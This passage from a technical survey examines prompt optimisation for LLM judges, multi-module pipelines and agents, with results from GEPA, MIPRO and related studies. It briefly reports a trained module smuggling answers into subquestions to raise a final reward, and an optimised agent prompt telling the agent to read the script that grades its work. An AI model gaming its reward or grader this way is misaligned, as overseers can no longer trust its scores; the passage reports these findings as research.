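Senior engineers set the reference grades for only 15 of the 54 directories, settling their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its grades were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to grade the other 39. For most of the set, the six rounds therefore measure agreement with another model, and a judge could score higher by sharing that model's grading tendencies.

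The score on a small tuning subset was also far too high. A prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human grades on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If it matched 12 of the 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting and lucky selection probably explain much of this drop. But if the 15 were the ones the engineers graded, the source of the grades also changed, so the two effects can't be separated.

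### Several criteria in one prompt

Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, studied a judge that had to grade several qualities at once. It rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the article. They tuned it with a version of TextGrad on 160 expert-rated summaries and tested it on another 480.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, and a much larger Qwen3 model wrote the criticism and the new instructions. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings, averaged over the four criteria. The correlation is 1 when judge and experts rank the summaries identically and around 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

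Darshan and Divekar tested five versions of the experiment. One gave each criterion its own prompt and optimisation run. The other four used a single prompt for all the criteria and differed in which optimisation steps handled the criteria together. They ran each version with and without a check that rejected any prompt with a higher error on validation examples, which made ten set-ups, each with three runs of twelve steps.

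In six of the ten, no step improved on the seed prompt, which said only "Rate from 1 to 5" for each criterion. The largest gain, from 0.274 to 0.305, came from separate prompts with the validation check. Even that is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of the twelve steps.

Darshan and Divekar blame this partly on vague feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely the suggested edits focused on a given criterion. The edits averaged 9.0 out of 10 when the model writing them dealt with one criterion at a time, but 3.7 when it dealt with all four. Part of the drop comes from the measure itself, because the rater had to mark feedback down for addressing other criteria, however specific it was. Vague feedback also can't explain why two of the single-prompt versions did so poorly, because their feedback was as focused as the feedback for separate prompts.

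Those failures may come from instructions that interfere with each other. Darshan and Divekar took the instruction with the best test results for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four in one prompt. The combined prompt's correlation was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separate prompts and 0.284 for the seed prompt. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, and Darshan and Divekar suggest that the judge gave too much weight to the longer one.

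Results were much better with stronger models. With DeepSeek v4 in every role, all five versions improved. Separate prompts gained the most, rising from 0.287 to 0.403, but the single prompts started at about 0.38 and reached 0.41 to 0.43, so a single prompt was the better choice for that judge. It also needed a quarter as many judge calls.

### Outcomes instead of human grades

Quinn and colleagues tuned their judge of customer service agents with RubricForge, a method that needs no human grades because it takes the correct verdicts from the final state of τ-bench's database. GEPA rewrote a general-purpose rubric using 85 transcripts for training and 26 for selection. The judge's agreement with the correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20 of the 26 selection transcripts.

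The new rubric lists what to look for in a transcript, such as whether the agent checked the order and completed the request. In one test case, the booking tool reported that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The judge passed this run under the general rubric and failed it under the new one.

The new rubric cut false passes from 9 to 6 of the 52 failed test runs, a reduction of a third that Quinn and colleagues describe as roughly half. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs. With the new one, it passed 20% of the successes and 11.5% of the failures, so a prompt whose true success rate was 10 points higher would score less than 1 point higher. The counts are small, but an optimiser could hardly use so small a difference.

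Adding labelled examples instead of rewriting the rubric made the judge worse. With four example transcripts in its prompt, it passed 17 of the 52 failed runs.

RubricForge treats an unreadable verdict as a fail, which is safer than recording a 3 when the aim is to keep broken agents out of service. But this would not have prevented a failure like the placeholder one. Only 4 of the 26 selection transcripts were successes, so a rubric that made the judge fail everything would have judged 22 of them correctly and scored higher than the winning rubric. RubricForge also keeps the output format outside the text that GEPA can edit, so GEPA is less likely to break the format by accident, but an overly strict rubric could still have won.

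### Tuning the judge again and again

A judge that agrees with people today may stop agreeing when customers ask different questions. *PromptOps* tests whether repeated tuning can maintain that agreement. Its judges graded streams of 500 chatbot responses from online shopping conversations. After each response, the system received the average of three human ratings from 1 to 5. It retuned the judge's prompt after responses 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using GEPA, SIMBA, a method that rewrites only the rubric, or one of two methods that choose worked examples. Some set-ups combined two or three of these methods.

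In the main test, the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly after response 214. The table gives the median error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge over three streams of the type where rubric rewriting did worst. The percentages are relative to the judge's error with the unmodified seed prompt.

| Responses | Rubric rewriting | GEPA, then choice of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the change | 0.36 (55% lower) | 0.37 (57% lower) |
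| 215–265, just after it | 1.10 (78% higher) | 0.58 (14% lower) |
| 266–417, after one retuning | 1.33 (106% higher) | 0.51 (24% lower) |
| 418–500, after another | 0.44 (36% lower) | 0.52 (19% lower) |

A tuned judge can therefore be much worse than an untouched one when conditions change, and the next retuning can fail to fix it. The choice of examples may explain why the fix was delayed. At response 265, the system compared new prompts on responses 96 to 163, all from before the change. The comparison didn't include newer responses until response 417.

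All twelve set-ups that *PromptOps* tested this way ended the streams with lower errors than the seed prompt, but that prompt was a weak starting point. It dealt only with bias, although the dataset also covers toxicity and personalisation, and it told the judge to score each response relative to others that it could not see. All the results are in mean absolute error, which the set-ups may have lowered partly by learning which grades were common at the time, much as a constant 3 did for Wahi. This would fit the sharp losses when the mix of grades changed.

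In a smaller test with the GPT judge, retuning whenever the average error over the last twenty responses reached 0.4 worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. The overall error was 0.47 rather than 0.53 with rubric rewriting, and 0.49 rather than 0.59 with GEPA. But this took more tuning rounds and needed an immediate human rating of every response, which few services could get.

Kong and colleagues use a cheaper check at Netflix. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, and the majority verdict becomes the reference. If $M$ is a measure of agreement with that verdict, the judge $J$ passes the check when

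$$M(J)\ge \mathrm{mean}(M(H))-2\,\mathrm{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(H)$ stands for the individual raters' scores on the same measure. If a week's texts are hard and the raters disagree more, the limit drops. The judge stayed above it throughout a five-week trial, so the trial never tested the retuning that a failure would trigger.

### Where tuning helped and how many labels it took

| Work | Labels | Result |
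|---|---|---|
| Wahi | 15 grades from engineers, 39 from a model | No gain from rewriting the rubric, and three more matches than at the start from changing the output order |
| Darshan and Divekar | Expert ratings of 160 summaries for tuning and 480 for testing | No gain in six of ten set-ups with Qwen3, but gains in all five with DeepSeek v4 |
| Quinn and colleagues | 173 automatic outcomes, none from people | Three fewer false passes, no significant gain in overall agreement |
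| *PromptOps* | Human ratings of all 500 responses in a stream | Lower error at the end, but sometimes higher after a change |
| Kong and colleagues | About 900 human verdicts, with written reasons for each fail | Gains on two of three criteria |

Tuning helped most when the seed prompt left much room for improvement and the models were strong enough to use better instructions. At Netflix, the judge that was already close to its maximum agreement with people gained nothing.

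Kong and colleagues tested the effect of the written reasons by comparing two versions of their loop over eight random splits of the data. One showed the proposer only the cases where judge and rater gave different verdicts, while the other added cases where both had failed a text for different reasons. On one criterion, every rewrite based on verdicts alone made the judge miss more bad texts, so the loop kept the original rubric. When the proposer also saw the differing reasons, the judge caught more bad texts and passed slightly more good ones.

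Agreement among several judges is no substitute for human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people than before.

A few labels can be enough to try the method. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 human-graded samples with a DSPy optimiser that adds worked examples to the judge's prompt. The judge's alignment with the human grades rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but the test used only ten other samples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used far more labelled outputs, 540 to tune a judge and 108 to test it.

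Measuring the improvement can take more labels than producing it. Suppose a new prompt changes a fifth of the judge's grades from right to wrong or the reverse, and exact agreement rises by 9 points, about as much as in Wahi's last round. With 54 held-out outputs, the standard error of that gain would be about 6 points, so the gain could easily be luck. With 200 outputs, the standard error would be about 3 points. The shop would need all 200 of its graded replies for the test alone, and would have to grade more for the tuning.

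## Tasks made of several steps, components or requirements

Many tasks are harder than grading a reply or sorting a message because several things have to go right at once. Researchers often call these tasks compositional, but the word has at least four meanings, and an optimiser that helps with one kind of compositional task may not help with another.

| Meaning | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|
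| Chained reasoning steps | One model call works out a refund from the price, the discount and the postage |
| Several modules | One module sorts the message and another writes the reply |
| Several requirements at once | A reply must give the refund date, stay under 120 words and promise nothing outside the policy |
| New combinations of familiar parts | The prompt covers gift cards and late parcels separately, and a customer asks about a gift card in a late parcel |

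### How errors multiply

Suppose the shop's program needs both the right category and a good reply. If each module is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the program succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. For $m$ modules with accuracies $a_1$ to $a_m$, the success rate is

$$S=a_1\times a_2\times\dots\times a_m$$

If an optimiser finds a prompt that raises the sorting module's accuracy to 90%, the program's success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The 10-point improvement in the module adds only 8 points to the final score. In a program with four modules at 80%, the same improvement would add 5 points, from 41% to 46%.

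An 8-point gain is easy to miss with 16 examples, because a score of 64% then has a standard error of 12 points. Reducing the standard error to 4 points takes 144 examples. Running both versions on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, but 16 is still a very small set.

The same arithmetic applies to requirements and reasoning steps. If a reply has five requirements and the model meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all five 59% of the time. If a calculation has ten steps and each is 95% reliable, the result is correct 60% of the time.

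Real errors are rarely independent. The program could succeed 80% of the time if both of the shop's modules fail on the same difficult messages, but only 60% if they always fail on different ones. A later module can also correct an earlier mistake, for example when the reply module recognises a refund request that the sorting module labelled as billing.

### What a final score hides

A final score of 64% doesn't show which module to improve. Each module could be right 80% of the time, or the sorting could be perfect and the replies good only 64% of the time. MIPRO uses the scores of many combinations of prompts to estimate which module needs improving. The shop could find out more directly by having staff check a sample of the assigned categories.

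A program's score can also rise while one of its modules stops doing its job. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a program in which one model split a question into smaller ones and a much weaker model answered them. They changed the models' weights by reinforcement learning and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of smaller questions that already contained the correct answer, from 14% to 60%. Adding a penalty for departing from the assigned role removed 86% of the accuracy gain.

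They did not test prompt optimisers, but an optimiser that selects prompts only by their final score would also keep one that produced this shortcut. This matters if the owner wants to check the intermediate steps or give the smaller questions to several models at once.

Some optimisers try to work out how much each part of a prompt contributes to its score. In *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the prompt into components, change one at a time and estimate its effect from the change in the validation score. They report average gains of up to 2.16 points over other methods. The effect of a single component may be smaller still, so the estimates need a large validation set or repeated runs.

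When a model has to reason through several steps in a single call, which edits help seems to depend on the task. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares edits made by several optimisers. Edits that made the prompt more complex were correlated with worse results on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Edits that asked for step-by-step work were correlated with better results on logical and sequential tasks. The edits may not have caused these differences.

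A longer search doesn't reliably improve this kind of reasoning either. Chen tripled the rollouts on LiveBench-Math for DCPS, the method without reflection or evolution, and its selection scores rose while its held-out scores fell. The final selection scores were 21 and 13.5 points above the held-out scores on the two target models.

### HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench

GEPA's published results include three benchmarks that involve several modules or requirements. On HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used a program with four modules:

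1. The program searches Wikipedia with the original question, and a module summarises the results.
2. A second module writes a new query for whatever is still missing.
3. The program searches again, and a third module summarises the new results.
4. A fourth module answers the question.

The HoVer program is the same except that its last module writes a third query instead of an answer. Its score depends on finding all the documents needed to check a claim, not on deciding whether the claim is true. In the IFBench program, one module answers a request and another rewrites the answer to follow the user's rules.

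| Benchmark | Target model | Seed prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B | 42.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| HoVer | Qwen3 8B | 35.33 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| IFBench | Qwen3 8B | 36.90 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |

The clearest gain is on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, where the number of correct answers out of 300 rose from 114 with the seed prompts to 174 with MIPROv2 and 207 with GEPA. MIPROv2 needed demonstrations to improve on the seed prompts, and its score stayed at 114 (38.00%) when it could change only the instructions.

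GEPA's other leads are smaller. On HoVer with GPT-4.1 Mini, the instruction-only version of MIPROv2 scored 51.33, one claim out of 300 behind GEPA. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored 5 points more than the seed prompts, out of a possible 294.

Part of GEPA's lead on HotpotQA and HoVer may come from using written comments on each stage of the document search. A developer who has only a final score could not supply these comments. MIPROv2 does not use written comments, and the version of TextGrad in these experiments could not use separate comments for each module.

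Chen's experiments with DCPS, which receives no comments, give mixed evidence on how much comments matter. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, DCPS scored 6 points below GEPA, which fits the idea that comments on each search help. But on HoVer, DCPS beat GEPA by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 3.3 with Qwen3 8B. It made up for the missing comments there by trying many more prompts, which took about as many rollouts as GEPA used and far more than DCPS used on the other benchmarks.

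IFBench's test set uses 58 kinds of rule that do not appear in the training or selection examples, which helps explain why the gains are small. In Chen's experiments, the DCPS prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on the selection set and 51.5% on the test set. Most of this 45-point gap probably comes from the difference between the rules. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, but the rollout count implies that 20 prompts were scored on 30 examples, in which case luck would add about 17 points at most.

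The published IFBench scores also include half points, presumably for outputs that followed one of two rules, so they may overstate how often the model followed every rule. The shop needs that figure if it can't send a reply that breaks even one rule.

### Merging modules from different prompts

GEPA normally changes one module per round, so different branches of its search can improve different modules. Its optional Merge step tries to combine them:

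1. It picks two versions of the program that descend from the same earlier version, where neither descends from the other.
2. It checks that both score at least as well as that ancestor and that at least one module has changed in only one of them.
3. For each module changed in only one version, it takes the changed prompt. If both versions changed a module, it takes the prompt from the higher-scoring version.
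4. GEPA tests the combined program on a minibatch, then on the full selection set if it passes.

Suppose one branch raises the shop's sorting module from 80% to 90% and another does the same for the reply module. Each branch succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. A merged version would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time if the modules don't affect each other. But a reply prompt written for the old sorting module could work less well with the new one's output.

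The table shows how many points Merge added to GEPA's test score, or took away, in the original experiments and in Chen's later runs.

| Benchmark | Target model | Agrawal and colleagues | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| HoVer | Qwen3 8B | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 Mini | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| IFBench | Qwen3 8B | −10.4 | −11.6 |
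| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| PUPA | Qwen3 8B | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +2.0 | +3.4 |

Most of these differences could be luck. The two mathematics benchmarks use only one module, so Merge has nothing to combine, but Chen's scores on them differed by 1 to 4 points between runs with and without Merge. The gains on HoVer and IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini did not recur in Chen's runs.

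The fall on IFBench with Qwen3 8B did recur. In the original experiments, the score dropped from 38.61 to 28.23, well below the seed prompts' 36.90. The selection scores did not reveal this problem. GEPA returns the program with the highest selection score, and the seed prompts were among the options, so the merged program must have scored at least as well as they did on the selection rules. It did much worse than they did on the new rules in the test.

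Agrawal and colleagues think Merge came at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B, since they used the same settings for both models and Merge works best once the branches have developed different strengths. Chen suggests that merging may be unstable on tasks with strict formats. But GEPA got a similar result without Merge, scoring 30.44 on the same task when Agrawal and colleagues made it always revise the best prompt.

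### Tasks in a computer terminal

An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as running commands, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether GEPA's improvements to an agent carry over to new tasks. They used hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as setting up a web server or recovering a password. Automatic checks rather than an LLM judge decide whether the agent passes. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and attempted each task twice.

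Wang and colleagues first gave GEPA 200 rollouts to improve the prompt on 12 tasks. They then tested the new prompt on those tasks and 10 others, and gave GEPA another 200 rollouts to improve it on all 22.

| Stage | Original prompt | GEPA's prompt | Length of GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, after optimising on them | 62.5% | 70.8% | 103 lines |
| 22 tasks, 10 of them new | 56.8% | 54.5% | 103 lines |
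| 22 tasks, after optimising on all of them | 56.8% | 72.7% | 195 lines |

The original prompt had five lines. Much of what GEPA added was lessons about particular tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. For the web server task, the optimised prompt included the folder where a test page had to go. It also included an instruction to read the script that would check the agent's work, so part of any gain may come from learning what the script checks.

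Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted to the first 12 tasks. The contents of the prompt support this, but the scores alone are weak evidence. With GEPA's prompt, the agent passed two more attempts out of 24 than with the original on the first 12 tasks, and one fewer out of 44 on all 22. If the results on the first 12 tasks were the same in both comparisons, the agent passed 7 of 20 attempts at the new tasks with GEPA's prompt and 10 of 20 with the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

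The 72.7% comes from the tasks used for optimisation, so it doesn't measure how well the longer prompt would do on new ones. Wang and colleagues also work for RELAI.ai, whose optimiser came first at every stage. That optimiser rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do, which is sensible when one prompt has to serve many tasks.

### A deep-research agent

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that GEPA can improve an agent on new tasks. The agent answers questions with a report that cites sources. One module plans the work and writes the report, and the other searches a fixed collection of documents. GEPA optimised both modules' prompts using 24 training tasks and 24 selection tasks. The test used 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets.

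Each report received a score of

$$R=g\,(w_1 l+w_2 r+w_3 f+w_4 n)$$

Here $g$ measures whether the answer is correct, and a wrong answer reduces the whole score to zero. The other terms are the share of links that work ($l$), whether the sources are relevant ($r$), whether they support the specific claims ($f$), and whether the citations have the right numbers ($n$). LLM judges assessed relevance, support, and the correctness of answers that simpler checks could not settle. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the importance of each citation measure.

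On the held-out tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Scores rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Two more runs with different random choices gained 0.130 and 0.112.

The gain on the selection set was 0.202, more than twice the held-out gain in the same run. Lumer and colleagues conclude that this overstatement came mostly from selection on a small set with noisy judges, and that the lists of training questions, answers and sources in the prompts had little effect. The lists took up 52% of one module's prompt and 39% of the other's, which could suggest memorisation, but the optimised prompts gained only 0.090 on those training questions.

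The useful additions were general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. In a separate analysis of 200 held-out tasks, the agent improved mainly at citing sources. Its score for supported claims rose from 0.527 to 0.622, while its score for correct answers rose from 0.895 to 0.925.

Lumer and colleagues also removed the memorised material from the winning prompts and kept the general rules. On 100 held-out tasks, this shorter version scored 0.047 higher than the seed prompts, while the full version scored 0.083 higher. A developer who already knew the rules might therefore get much of the benefit without a search, though with only 100 tasks the 0.047 gain could be due to chance.

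The improvement seems to have depended on detailed feedback. In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues gave the proposer one overall number instead of comments on each part of the score. The held-out result fell by 0.021, compared with a rise of 0.075 when the proposer received comments. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the difference is consistent with the idea that a proposer needs feedback on what went wrong in a task with several parts.

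It is harder to tell which module's prompt produced the gain. GEPA changed one prompt at a time, and the three changes that led to the winning candidate raised the selection score by 0.054, 0.069 and 0.079. But the variation between tasks implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a change measured on 24 tasks, so none of the three gains is clearly distinguishable from noise on its own.

The scores depend heavily on judges, and the human check was small. One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources, and the factual-support judge's labels matched on 80% of the pairs compared. The improvement also appeared when Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, rescored 12 held-out tasks, so the gain is unlikely to come only from one company's models rating their own style higher.

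### New combinations of familiar parts

None of these experiments tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that the system already knows. SCAN and COGS are benchmarks designed to test it. In SCAN, which has a vocabulary of about 20 words, a model turns simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, a model that knows "jump" and "walk twice" should be able to carry out "jump twice". According to *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024), COGS covers more of natural language, including familiar words in new grammatical roles and more deeply nested sentences.

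Language models can do well on such tests with the right prompt. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that least-to-most prompting, a method designed by people, solved SCAN with only 14 worked examples. The method has the model solve simpler parts of a problem first.

Direct tests of automatic optimisers are scarce. The papers that introduced OPRO, EvoPrompt, MIPRO and GEPA report no results on SCAN or COGS. HotpotQA can't fill this gap because its training and test questions both need facts from several documents, so a prompt can succeed by describing a search routine that suits them all. IFBench tests unfamiliar rules rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

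The closest test is a communication game in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026). One model sees a string of letters and sends a short coded message. A second model, from a different company, has to pick that string from a list. GEPA rewrites each model's prompt separately, and the only feedback after each round is whether the choice was right.

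In the easier version, an object has four letters from an alphabet of eight, which makes 4,096 possible objects. A message has twelve symbols of two kinds, so the models can use three symbols for each letter. If they know the code for every letter in every position, they can communicate about an object they have never seen. Anand and colleagues report that the optimised prompts contained such a code, and that it worked better on new objects than a comparison without a codebook. It still worked when the models could no longer see earlier rounds, so the code was in the prompts themselves.

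The harder version has three letters from an alphabet of six, but only eight symbols per message. Three symbols per letter would take nine, so the models have to turn the whole object into a single number. If the letters stand for the digits 0 to 5, an object with the digits 2, 4 and 1 becomes

$$2\times 36+4\times 6+1=97$$

The number 97 is 01100001 in binary, which fits into eight symbols. The models did little better than chance with the basic set-up. Anand and colleagues then penalised the sender for using the same message for different objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view and optimised the sender first. Some runs then produced a code that worked on new objects, but others did not. The game is also artificial, so performance on it is weak evidence of how often an optimised prompt would handle new combinations in customer messages.

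*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence from BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world. The agent has one module that describes the scene and another that chooses the next move, and it is scored by the share of episodes in which it completes its mission. On PutNext, where the agent has to put one object next to another, a standard single-prompt agent never succeeded, while the two-module agent with optimised prompts succeeded in 72.5% of episodes.

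PutNext draws on skills from the simpler tasks, such as finding an object and picking it up. But Fernandes and colleagues optimised these prompts on PutNext itself, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could combine skills learned on the simpler tasks.

Worked examples of the separate parts of a task may not prepare a model to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that examples of simple tasks could make open models worse at a task that combined them, because the models struggled to recognise which skill to use and when. Results improved when the examples were matched to the steps of the combined task. The study did not test an optimiser, but the finding is relevant to optimisers that add demonstrations to a prompt. If the shop expects questions about gift cards in late parcels, it should include some in the selection set,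 because a prompt that handles each topic separately may still fail when a question involves both.
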